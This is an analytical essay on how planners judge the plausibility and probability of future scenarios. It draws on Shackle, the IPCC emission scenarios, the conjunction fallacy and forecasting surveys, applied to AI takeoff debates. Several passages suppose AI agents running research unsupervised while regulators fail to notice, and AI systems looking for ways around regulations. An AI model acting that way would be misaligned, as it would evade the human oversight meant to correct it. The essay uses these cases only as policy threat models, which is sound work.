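Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, call a scenario sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". They develop a set of indications of plausibility that planners can look for, and illustrate it with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. The approach suits a city well because planners can compare it with other cities. For example, a planner who imagines Phoenix using half as much water could look for another desert city that already uses only that much.

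No one has ever observed a takeoff in AI research. This lack of precedent isn't a sufficient reason to reject the scenario, because planners would then have to reject everything that happens for the first time. In 1940, nobody had seen a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, but physicists had good evidence that one could occur. They had measured that a splitting uranium nucleus releases more than one neutron, and they had a theory of what those neutrons would do next.

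Evidence supports some parts of the takeoff scenario. AI systems already help programmers write code, for instance. But an adviser needs a theory of how research speeds up as machines do more of it to argue from this that AI could bring ten years of progress in one year, and competing theories of AI development lead to different conclusions. Wiek and colleagues' standard works best where people already agree on what the evidence would show. Two advisers can accept every measurement, though, and still disagree about whether the whole takeoff scenario could occur.

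The philosopher Nordmann calls a further difficulty "plausibility squared". A scenario writer must judge what would be plausible in an imagined world that is itself only a more or less plausible successor to the present one. Present experience becomes a less reliable guide to each next step as the scenario departs further from the present. Suppose the ministry asks whether its licensing authority could keep up with developers six months into a takeoff. Officials know how regulators behave now, but they would be applying that knowledge to a world in which AI systems might draft the regulations and look for ways around them.

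### Plausible to whom

Whether a scenario seems plausible also depends on who is judging it. *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios* proposes that users respond to how the story is told, how credible they find its source, and how well it fits their worldview. Researchers have begun to test such effects in experiments. On a relational account, plausibility is partly a relation between a scenario and the people considering it. People will normally find a scenario plausible if they think it probable, but they can also find one plausible without thinking it probable.

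Urueña López (2019), in *Understanding "plausibility"*, takes a relational approach and separates two roles of plausibility. Its limiting role is to help planners decide which scenarios to exclude, and its enabling role is to help people think about futures they would otherwise ignore. An official who uses plausibility only to exclude scenarios might delete the takeoff scenario for lack of evidence, while one who cares about the enabling role might keep it because working through it revealed that a licence required at release would come too late. For that purpose, the scenario only has to be credible enough for officials to take it seriously.

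A relational account explains how two competent advisers can read the same scenario and judge its plausibility differently, but it is less helpful for deciding which of them is right. If a scenario were plausible simply because a group found it so, the Shell managers who expected oil supply to keep up with demand would have made no mistake, even though they had overlooked important facts. The account therefore also needs a standard for what people should know before their judgments count.

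### Likelihood and the strength of knowledge

Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022), in *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context*, connect plausibility both to how likely something is and to how strong the knowledge behind that judgment is. An engineer might give a 10% chance that a new data centre will open more than a year late, after looking at hundreds of earlier projects. An adviser might also give AI takeoff a 10% chance, based on a few arguments and a hunch. The two estimates are the same, but a single new argument could reasonably move the adviser's to 2% or 40%.

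The forecasting platform Metaculus worked with the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from AI, to build four AI scenarios set in 2030, and asked for forecasts related to them. About 20 people took part in the workshop, but on average only five or six answered each question. Metaculus warned readers that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience" and were not fully authoritative.

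For takeoff, this approach allows an answer such as "probably under 10%, but we know very little". It doesn't determine whether 10% is enough to include the scenario, but it suggests that officials should be slow to exclude a scenario because of a low estimate they have little confidence in.

### Shackle's potential surprise

The economist G. L. S. Shackle wanted to do without probability for decisions of this kind. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, argues that Shackle's theory could give scenario planning the theoretical basis it lacks. Scenario planners at Shell noticed the connection in the 1980s, and Shackle wrote to Shell's chief economist, Michael Jefferson, of the "essential unity" between his ideas and the company's method.

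Shackle measured an outcome's plausibility by how surprised a decision-maker thinks she would be if it happened while she still saw the world as she does today. This surprise ranges from zero, if the outcome seems perfectly possible, to a maximum, if it seems completely impossible.

Degrees of surprise follow different rules from probabilities. Write P(T) for the probability of takeoff and s(T) for the surprise it would cause. Probabilities have to satisfy

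P(T) + P(not T) = 1,

so an adviser who raises one must lower the other. Degrees of surprise need not add up to anything. An adviser can consistently hold that

s(T) = 0 and s(not T) = 0,

meaning that she sees no obstacle to either. What she can't do is assign positive surprise to both, because one of the two must happen and she would be expecting to be surprised whatever occurred.

Probabilities cannot express this state of mind as simply. If she gave takeoff 50%, she would be making a definite claim and should accept a bet on it at even odds. By giving zero surprise to both outcomes, she says only that she has no good reason to rule either out.

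Probabilities and degrees of surprise also follow different rules when someone thinks of a new possibility. Suppose the ministry gives the slow future 30%, the continued one 50% and takeoff 20%. If officials then realize that governments might agree to halt the training of more powerful systems, and give this fourth future 10%, the other three have to share the remaining 90%, perhaps as 27%, 45% and 18%. With degrees of surprise, officials can add the new future and leave the others unchanged. Shackle thought this was a decisive advantage, because people facing an open future can never list every outcome.

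A defender of probability can reply that the ministry should have reserved some probability for "something else". If it had set aside 10%, it could have moved 6 percentage points of that to the halt without changing the other three probabilities. Shackle thought that people who kept such a reserve were only acknowledging that their list was incomplete, and that they would still have to adjust their numbers as new possibilities emerged. He was right that nobody knows how large the reserve should be, but adjusting the numbers is sometimes right. Officials who learn of a serious chance that governments will halt training, for example, should become less confident of a takeoff.

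Shackle's other argument is about what he called crucial decisions, which change the circumstances in which people make them. A ministry that introduces licensing can't go back and see what developers would have done without it, so it can't build up a record of repeated trials as someone tossing a coin can. This is a good argument against treating the odds as frequencies, but a subjective probability expresses how confident a person is and doesn't require repetition. Derbyshire recognises this reply and rests the case against subjective probability on the incomplete list of outcomes. He believes the two arguments together can settle the debate in favour of plausibility, which seems too strong given what a reserve can do.

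To choose between policies using the theory, the decision-maker finds the possible gain and the possible loss that attract the most attention for each policy, given their size and how surprising they would be. If none of the three futures in the ministry's table would surprise officials, these are each policy's best and worst scores: 9 and 0 for waiting, 8 and 3 for licensing, and 7 and 4 for response capacity. The ministry then compares these pairs according to how much loss it will accept for the chance of a gain. Derbyshire notes that this resembles the choice of extreme outcomes in the two-by-two matrix.

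Shackle's question is useful to put to a sceptic about takeoff, who has to explain what stands in the way. It is much less useful for scenarios with many steps. Suppose takeoff requires ten developments in a row, and an adviser gives each an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all ten is about 11%. Yet none of the steps would surprise her much, so if she considers them one at a time, she may find the whole sequence unsurprising too. Shackle's scale makes a sequence at least as surprising as its most surprising step, but it has no way of adding up small doubts. Shell's exploration staff added up such doubts when they questioned whether every oil province would deliver.

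### The dispute over attaching probabilities

Planners who refuse to give probabilities still have to decide how to spend money. A ministry that spends nine-tenths of its AI budget on promoting adoption and one-tenth on emergency planning has judged which futures deserve attention, even if it hasn't written down any odds. That judgment would be easier to criticise if officials stated it. The other main argument for probabilities is that readers who aren't given any will supply their own, and will probably know less than the people who wrote the scenarios.

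Opponents reply that nobody knows enough to justify the probabilities. They also worry about how probabilities affect the people using the scenarios. Derbyshire reports Jefferson's account that Shell deliberately attached no probabilities to its scenarios in the 1970s because people concentrated on the numbers and lost interest in examining futures that seemed unlikely but could do great damage.

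The disagreement is partly about professional culture. Derbyshire summarises work by Ramírez and Selin, who connect it to disputes over whether scenario work should be quantitative or qualitative, whether prediction is possible under deep uncertainty, and whether the method is a science or an art. Ramírez and Selin want planners to combine plausibility and probability rather than choose between them. The ministry could, for example, include a takeoff scenario because someone has described a credible mechanism, work through its consequences without assigning probabilities, and ask for probabilities only when it has to divide the budget.

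Anyone who assigns a probability to a scenario has to be clear about what the probability refers to. A scenario with named companies, dates and a sequence of twenty events has almost no chance of coming true exactly as written, and the same is true of any other equally detailed story. It is more useful to estimate how likely the world is to resemble one scenario more than the others, though officials then have to decide what counts as a resemblance.

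### The climate precedent

Climate researchers debated what it means to call a scenario plausible long before AI planners did. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. It gave them no probabilities, and in its next assessment it said the six illustrative ones should be considered "equally sound". Climate models using the scenarios projected 1.4 to 5.8°C of warming by 2100.

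The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that policymakers needed to know whether the top of that range was a serious prospect or a remote one. If the experts didn't say, everyone else would guess. Treating everything as equally likely wouldn't solve the problem, because the result depends on what is treated as equally likely. Suppose emissions can be low, medium or high, and so can the climate's sensitivity to them, which makes nine combinations. If each step up in either factor adds the same amount of warming, these produce five levels of warming, and only one combination produces the hottest. The hottest level then has an 11% chance if the combinations are equally likely, but a 20% chance if the levels are. Schneider made the same kind of point using the IPCC's scenarios and real climate models.

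Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain world* (2001). They argued that scientists can estimate probabilities in nature from repeated measurements, but that population, technology and politics follow a single course, which depends on choices people have yet to make. Expert odds, they said, would make opinion look like measurement and hide how uncertain the future was. This is a strong objection to presenting the odds as scientific results, but a weaker one to what Schneider asked for, which was that experts state their subjective judgments openly.

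Later events gave Schneider some support. Researchers developed four new pathways, again without probabilities. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre it reaches by 2100. Many scientists and journalists called it "business as usual", meaning what would happen without new climate policy. Hausfather and Peters objected in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020) that RCP8.5 was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. It required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, which they thought was becoming less plausible every year.

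Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended the pathway the same year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that its total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of actual emissions, and argued that it remained useful for planning up to the middle of the century. Both sides could be right about their facts, because a pathway can match 15 years of emissions and still depend on a later coal boom that never comes. In its 2021 report on the physical science, the IPCC noted that recent developments in energy had made such high-emission scenarios look unlikely, although it still used one.

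RCP8.5, a high-emissions climate scenario, was a legitimate choice for designing a sea wall that had to withstand worse-than-expected conditions. It was a mistake to use it as the expected future. A stated probability might have discouraged that, though it would have needed revising as renewable energy became cheaper. AI scenarios could be misused in the same way, because people could easily come to treat a vivid account of takeoff, or a comforting one of slow progress, as the expected future.

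### What AI planners do about probabilities

The British government's scenario writers left likelihood out of their five AI scenarios. Sarma and colleagues also advise planners not to debate precise probabilities. They compare AGI to a conflict over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, which governments should plan for even if they think it unlikely. They add that an official can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a given action would change the odds. This is sensible advice about whether to plan, but officials need more than this to decide how much to spend.

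In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to weigh its slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, and the result shows how difficult the question is to word. The survey asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow progress, which leaves about half for moderate. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the survey, originally reported these figures as the chances the average expert gave each scenario. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed out the mistake.

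A predicted share of votes is not a probability, because it also depends on how accurately the expert expects the panel to judge what happened. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to report it if it happens and 10% to report it mistakenly if it doesn't. On average, she expects 26% of the panel to report it. Another expert gives rapid progress a 50% chance but thinks the panel will be hard to convince, with 50% reporting it if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. His average is also 26%, so the two would give the same answer despite disagreeing widely about how likely rapid progress is.

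The institute asked indirectly so that it could score the answers later. As *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains, it needs to do this because it ties experts' pay to their accuracy. Nobody can directly measure whether progress was "rapid", but the institute can count the panel's votes. Because the question was indirect, some respondents may instead have answered the simpler question of how likely rapid progress was.

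The survey's respondents may also have understood the scenarios differently. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* calls this close to AGI, but one of the survey's researchers replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. If people can't agree on whether a scenario has happened, it is hard to know what they mean by its probability.

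In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would reach various levels of impact by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that its impact would be comparable to that of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture, and 11% to that of the rise of humans. Experts will therefore estimate probabilities for a future with almost no precedent, but their estimates give little information about how the world would get there. The estimates can also change quickly. Both experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) who had answered the same question nine months earlier had raised their expectations.

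The appliedAI Institute goes further and uses probabilities to label policies. It gives 5% to a plateau, 50% to continued progress and 45% to accelerated progress, in which AI contributes substantially to AI research. It calls the three scenarios exhaustive because one of them will describe events most closely. It marks measures needed only in the accelerated scenario, such as emergency fiscal plans, with "45%". That figure is the institute's own estimate of how likely the scenario is, but a reader could easily mistake it for a measure of how valuable the plans are. Even a 5% chance of an emergency can justify preparing plans if the emergency would be bad enough and the plans are cheap.

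Even so, the ministry can use the numbers to check how far its choice of policy depends on them. If it applies them to its own table, with accelerated progress standing in for takeoff, licensing has the highest expected score, at 6.25 against 5.65 for response capacity and 3.45 for waiting. If it keeps the plateau at 5% but lowers takeoff to 30%, response capacity scores highest. The preferred policy changes when takeoff is at 35%. Advisers who favour 15% and 30% for takeoff can therefore leave their disagreement unresolved, because both would choose response capacity, but the ministry should find out why advisers who favour 30% and 45% disagree, because they would choose different policies.

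## How people judge plausibility in experiments

In the two-by-two method, participants describe outcomes that are meant to be "extreme, yet still plausible". Its advocates expect the word "plausible" to elicit more unusual futures than "probable" would. If people take the two words to mean much the same thing, a ministry that asks its advisers for plausible AI futures will mostly get the futures those advisers already expect.

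### Probable, plausible and surprising values

Derbyshire and colleagues tested this in 2021 on 264 university graduates recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Everyone considered both Covid-19 deaths in England and UK house prices. After a short training session, they studied diagrams of the causes behind each outcome. One diagram showed weak vaccine protection and a return to normal social life leading to more cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Participants also saw the current figures, 2,989 deaths in August 2021 and a median house price of £264,244.

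Participants then gave a high and a low value for deaths the following February and for house prices the following August. Depending on their group, they were asked for "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" values. The main measure was the gap between each person's high and low values. The averages below combine results from a simple and a complex version of the diagrams.

| Wording | Gap in house prices | Gap in monthly deaths |
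|---|---|---|
| Probable | £76,000 | 5,100 |
| Plausible | £91,000 | 7,400 |
| Surprising | £193,000 | 25,000 |

For house prices, the "surprising" gap was 0.66 standard deviations wider than the "plausible" gap and 0.85 wider than the "probable" gap, which are fairly large effects. For deaths, the differences were smaller, at 0.29 and 0.33. The "plausible" gap was wider than the "probable" gap by only 0.27 standard deviations for house prices and 0.19 for deaths.

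According to the paper's abstract, "probable" and "plausible" values did not differ significantly. That is true of the estimates of deaths, but for house prices the researchers' own test did find a difference (p = 0.039). The p-value matches a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. With about 88 people per wording, the experiment would also miss a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations more than half the time, so it can't establish that the two words have the same effect. The results suggest that "plausible" makes people's estimates slightly more extreme, if at all, and has a much smaller effect than "surprising".

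The result for deaths is less reliable than the one for house prices. Among people who saw the complex diagram, the average "surprising" gap was 10,120 deaths and the average "plausible" gap was 10,739, so the effect was slightly reversed. The overall difference came from people who saw the simple diagram, whose "surprising" gaps averaged almost 40,000 with a standard deviation of about 124,000. A few very large guesses must have raised that average.

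The researchers had expected complex diagrams to produce wider gaps, since more causes leave more room for something unusual to happen. Participants rated the complexity of the complex Covid-19 diagram 5.1 out of 7 and that of the simple one 3.6, but complexity had no significant effect on their estimates in either subject. Two opposite effects may have cancelled out, because people could also fall back on what they already know when a diagram is hard to follow. The ministry therefore shouldn't assume that a more elaborate chart of driving forces will make its advisers more imaginative.

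Participants also rated how well 11 statements described the word they had been given. Those in the "plausible" group tended to distinguish being likely from following a compelling story with nothing to block it. So at least some people can tell the two ideas apart in a questionnaire and still give similar numbers when asked for an estimate.

### Experience, theory and trust in the source

Derbyshire and colleagues explain their results by arguing that plausibility, like probability, ties people to what they already know. They cite a 2019 study in which Walton and colleagues found that participants in scenario planning judge plausibility by "what has gone on before", using their own past as a frame of reference. They also cite a 2001 finding by Chinn and Brewer that people compare a new statement with their existing knowledge, which can include facts, theories and gut feelings about how something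 works. An adviser who finds takeoff implausible might be relying on any of these, perhaps without knowing which.

The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't show it directly, because nobody recorded what participants believed beforehand. Everyone also received a current figure, so someone who knew nothing about house prices might have stayed close to £264,244 because it was the only number on the screen. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing different groups different starting figures, or by asking for people's expectations before showing them any figure.

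Wider estimates are also not necessarily better. A participant who answered "a million deaths" would have widened the gap even with no idea how that many people could die. The ministry could use the word "surprising" in its workshops, but it should then ask participants to explain how each surprising outcome could happen. Participants will still judge those explanations partly by their theories.

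The participants were not specialists in epidemics or housing, and the experiment did not cover AI. House prices have a long record and an obvious unit, whereas AI progress can be measured in many ways, and an expert's theory affects which measures seem worth projecting. Expertise could make the problem worse if a detailed theory makes experts less likely to consider outcomes it doesn't predict. It could also help, because someone who knows the theory well may know where it is most likely to fail. We can't tell from the experiment which effect is more common among AI researchers.

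It also tested people alone and online for about 20 minutes, while a real exercise can involve several days of group argument. Derbyshire and colleagues estimate that a reliable test of the whole method would need several hundred knowledgeable participants in comparable teams, which may be impossible to arrange. Testing the wording alone would be much easier. Researchers could ask AI specialists how they expect progress to happen, assign them one of the three words at random, and have them estimate the share of AI research that machines will do in 2035. The answers would show whether the wording affects estimates more or less than the specialists' theory of progress does.

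In *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios* (2020), Ricarda Schmidt-Scheele, who published *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios* the same year, studied the people who use scenarios rather than those who write them. She drew hypotheses from the philosophy of science, cognitive psychology, narrative theory and linguistics, and tested the main ones in an experiment. She argues that people's judgments of plausibility vary with the method behind a scenario. If this holds for AI, an adviser might accept a takeoff scenario when it is told as a story but reject the same scenario when it appears as a row in a table of factors.

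Her suggestion that the credibility of the source matters has some support from outside the laboratory. Braunreiter (2023), in *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status quo*, found that executives at Swiss utilities could choose from many published energy scenarios but often kept to a few, partly because they knew the organisations that published them. This finding is about which scenarios people use, and these may not be the ones they find plausible. A ministry that takes its AI scenarios only from familiar institutions still runs a risk, because those institutions may share a theory.

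### The conjunction effect

Detail also affects how likely a story seems, and often in the wrong direction. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A),

because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. A blackout caused by an AI system, for example, cannot be more probable than a blackout.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how easily people make the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. They described a fictional woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Most of them (85%) chose the second option. Linda sounds like a feminist and doesn't sound like a bank teller, so the added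 detail makes the description fit her better, even though fewer women could match it.

The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", so the researchers had another 119 people rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale. Of these, 82% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When another group saw "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still judged the feminist bank teller more likely. Training in statistics helped a good deal. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake on the rating scale.

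Knowledge of the subject did not help. Tversky and Kahneman asked practising physicians to rank a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood. In one case, a woman had a blood clot in her lung, which often causes shortness of breath but rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of physicians ranked the unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. Nearly all of those asked said they had understood that a patient could have other symptoms too. In a later discussion, many of the physicians were dismayed by their answers. Experts on AI may be just as prone to the mistake, but we can't confidently infer that from a study of physicians.

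The experiment most like a scenario was about tennis. In October 1980, 93 people ranked possible outcomes if Björn Borg, who had just won his fifth Wimbledon title, reached the next year's final. Of these people, 72% thought Borg was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. That can't be right, because every such comeback includes losing the first set. But a comeback suited their idea of Borg, so it seemed more likely.

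Some psychologists object that "probable" has several meanings in ordinary English. People who call the feminist bank teller more probable may only mean that she is a more believable character, which is not illogical. Far fewer people make the mistake when asked about frequencies, such as how many women out of 100 would fit each description, which supports this objection. The objection is also consistent with the later finding that "probable" and "plausible" lead to similar estimates.

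How people interpret the word "probable" doesn't fully explain why they favour more detailed outcomes, because they also did so in a bet that didn't use the word. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence of colours they chose came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The shorter sequence must appear whenever the longer one does, yet 65% of those playing for real money chose the longer.

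Which side is right may not matter much for scenario planning. If people misjudge probability, detailed scenarios will seem more likely than they are. If people only mean that a detailed story is more believable, officials who decide what is "plausible" will still favour detailed stories. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* applies this to futurists, whose added details can make a prediction more plausible but less probable. One simple precaution is to ask advisers for frequencies, such as how many of 100 futures consistent with what they know contain a takeoff, and how many contain the particular takeoff in the scenario.

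### A chain of eight steps

Suppose an adviser gives the ministry this takeoff story. Investors keep paying for larger data centres, AI agents learn to carry out research without supervision, and a leading company hands them most of its own research. The agents find much better training methods, and a shortage of chips doesn't slow them down. The company keeps this secret, regulators fail to notice, and rivals who hear rumours cut their safety tests to catch up.

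That makes eight steps. If each has an 85% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is

0.85⁸ ≈ 0.27,

or about 27%. The story becomes less likely than not at the fifth step, where the running total falls to 44%. For the whole to have an even chance, every step would need a probability of about 92%. Small disagreements also add up. An adviser who gives each step 90% arrives at 43%, while one who gives each step 80% arrives at 17%, though they might hardly notice their disagreement if they discussed the steps one at a time.

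A scenario writer can reply that the story is meant to represent a class of futures, not to predict one, and that the ministry needs to know how its licensing rule would work across that class. The same arithmetic supports this reply. A licence required at release comes too late if a company already relies on powerful unreleased systems for its research, and that takes only the first three steps of the story. Their combined probability is 0.85³, or about 61%, compared with 27% for the whole story, so an official who rejects the story as unlikely may be ignoring a much more likely problem. The true figure for that problem could be higher than 61%, because the company might reach the same point by another route, such as better algorithms on existing computers.

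But the reply holds only if the writer says which details define the class. If officials can't tell that the secrecy and the rumours are optional, they may prepare for those details and miss the defining ones.

The writer can also defend the detail because it exposes gaps. "AI accelerates and regulators fall behind" is more probable than the eight-step story, but it doesn't prompt anyone to ask what the regulators could have seen. A writer who has to explain why the regulators noticed nothing may discover that no law requires companies to report how they use their systems internally. The AI Futures Project discovered in the same way that its own plan was missing verification technology.

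Eidinow and Ramirez, in *The Aesthetics of Story-telling as a Technology of the Plausible*, describe how people can make a story plausible to one another. One person tells a story, another objects, and the first revises it until both are satisfied and can take it to a third. They compare the process to debugging software. It can reveal hidden assumptions, but adding an explanation to answer an objection makes the story more convincing and, by the conjunction rule, less probable as a whole. Planners can still benefit from the process by writing down each assumption as it emerges, then judging the policy against only the assumptions that affect it.

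### Storytelling craft

Two equally detailed stories can still differ in how well they are told. Eidinow and Ramirez argue that people judge a story partly by whether it feels right, which depends on their culture and their sense of who they are. They therefore think planners should use the craft of storytelling to make futures plausible. They base this argument on two cases and did no experiment.

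The Greek historian Herodotus describes how the Athenians chose between two readings of an oracle. When the Persians invaded in the fifth century BC, the oracle at Delphi first told the Athenians that their city would burn, then advised them to trust in their "wooden walls". Professional interpreters took this to mean the fleet but expected a defeat at sea, while the general Themistocles predicted a victory. According to Eidinow and Ramirez, most Athenians preferred his reading because it let them see themselves as people who stand and fight.

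The second case is Miami Beach in 2014, where scientists warned that rising seas would flood much of the city. Leading Florida politicians rejected the warnings, and developers kept building. Eidinow and Ramirez argue that the scientists' story was too ugly and too remote from people's experience to seem plausible, while the politicians told one of comfort and growth.

Both cases have other explanations. The Athenians had a fleet and a general who argued well, and a developer in Miami could fully believe the scientists' warning and still expect to sell the flats before the water arrived. Eidinow and Ramirez also say the Athenians found the oracle's first, horrifying message all too plausible, so ugliness alone can't explain why the warning in Miami failed to convince people. The difference may again be one of experience, since the Athenians faced an invading army, while many people in Miami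 had yet to experience a serious flood.

An experiment could separate the effect of writing quality from the effect of content by giving people the same AI scenario in a skilful version and a clumsy one. Until someone does this, the ministry should at least have the same writer produce its scenarios, at about the same length, so that it doesn't favour one future by accident. If a gifted writer spends a month on takeoff and an official summarises slow progress in a paragraph, readers may compare the writing instead of the futures.

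## The theories of AI development behind judgments of plausibility

Advisers who disagree about whether takeoff is plausible often hold different theories of how AI develops. A short argument suggests that nobody can do without such a theory when judging a future that has no precedent:

1. A future unlike anything in the past has no record of similar cases to count.
2. To call such a future plausible, people must connect it to something they know about the present.
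3. That connection is a general claim about how AI or society works, which makes it a theory.

If the premises are true, an adviser needs a theory to call takeoff plausible, and her colleague needs one to call it implausible.

### Testing the premises

Whether a future has precedents depends on how people describe it. Takeoff has none if it is described as machines taking over AI research. But if AI is described as another general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, planners can look at the earlier ones, which took decades to change the economy. The first premise is therefore false under some descriptions. Planners still need theory, though, because anyone who groups AI with electricity assumes it makes little difference that AI, unlike electricity, might help people install and improve it.

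The second premise does not cover people who call a future plausible because they see nothing to prevent it, as Shackle's theory allows, but the obstacles they see still depend on what they know. An official who has never heard that AI research needs scarce chips will see fewer obstacles than an engineer does, and so will find more futures plausible. If she instead deferred to experts and had no theory of AI herself, she would be assuming that experts can foresee how AI will develop, which is also a general claim. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved forecasts of AGI to check that claim against.

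The third premise seems to fail when a forecaster just extends a trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A forecaster who extends the trend since 2019 will expect a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) about four and a half years after Opus 4.5, while one who extends the trend since 2024 will expect it after about two years.

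Neither forecaster has to explain why horizons grow, but each assumes that one stretch of the record is a better guide than the other and that the trend will last another eight or nine doublings. They have also chosen which trend to extend. Rich economies have grown by a few per cent a year for generations, and someone who extends that trend instead will judge it implausible that AI could double output within a year.

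A defender of extrapolation can fairly reply that these theories are very modest and that modest theories often do well. Sarma and colleagues note that extrapolation worked reasonably well for Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but that it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Those are the events that separate the ministry's three futures.

The argument holds, but its conclusion is weaker than it first appears. To judge how plausible takeoff is, people need some claim about what will carry over from the present and for how long, but they don't need a detailed account of machine learning. A judgment that depends on a theory isn't necessarily arbitrary, since Shell's geologists also relied on theories, and had good ones.

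### AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025, two groups published accounts of AI that are now usually contrasted in this debate. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes a path from the AI systems of the time, through the automation of AI research, to superintelligence. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which it also counts as "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "normal technology" to describe current AI, to predict the foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat AI.

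*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the central claim of the normal technology view, which is that a long chain of events separates an increase in AI's capabilities from its effects on society, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system rather than when a laboratory develops it. Governments and firms can therefore intervene at many points in the chain. Many limits on AI's power also lie outside the technology, so an AI system could not remove them by improving its own design.

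In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they think the decisive events happen earlier in that chain. They expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to come out of it far more capable. For this to happen, only the AI companies need to adopt AI, and they are skilled at using it, lightly regulated and keen to speed up their own research. A superintelligent system could then help to overcome the obstacles in the rest of the economy, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

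Both views are harder to refute than their critics often assume. If hospitals took twenty years to adopt AI, that would not much weaken the case for *AI 2027*, because hospitals play little part in the loop it describes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep improving rapidly, so they found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025.

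Forecasters can also change their dates without changing their theory. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which the two groups wrote together, reports that three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* gave 2028, 2031 and 2031 as their median dates for "strong AGI" when they published the scenario. By November 2025 their medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033, but they still expected the same process to bring it about.

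The two groups disagree even about whether to write scenarios. Kokotajlo's group considers it a weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor offer no concrete picture of 2035 or 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such forecasting makes sense only within their opponents' worldview, because human choices could lead to very different futures. A ministry that collects published scenarios may therefore find a detailed one based on the Kokotajlo group's theory and nothing comparable based on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

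In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared a text warning that superintelligence could destroy humanity, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen in favour of faster technological growth, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on harm to marginalised communities. They argue that each kind of narrative treats AI's course as settled and so narrows the policies people consider. Because they compared only one text per group, they can show how this might happen but not how common it is. Their reading of DAIR also counts against the general claim, since they find that it regards AI as something people can reshape or refuse.

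Sarma and colleagues trace most of the disagreement about AGI to three disputes: whether present methods are enough, how fast capability spreads, and how quickly AI improves once it does AI research. An adviser can take any side in one without committing to a side in the others. Rapid progress inside laboratories and slow change outside them, for example, make a consistent future, so Narayanan and Kapoor seem to go too far when they warn that people who mix the two worldviews risk an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". That future would worry a regulator, who would see little of what was happening.

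### Whether present methods suffice

Developers train a language model to predict text and call its rate of error "loss". Loss has followed a power law over several orders of magnitude of computing power, so each doubling reduces it by about the same fraction. If that fraction were 5%, ten doublings would reduce loss by about 40% but would require 1,024 times as much computing power. Even if the law is reliable, steady progress therefore depends on someone continuing to pay for much larger computers.

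People who think present methods are enough to reach AGI see no reason for the scaling law to break down at any particular scale. They also point out that as models grew, they learned skills ranging from programming to medicine, which they take as evidence that the models are learning something general. On this view, AGI needs more computing power, good data and incremental improvements, and could arrive by the early 2030s.

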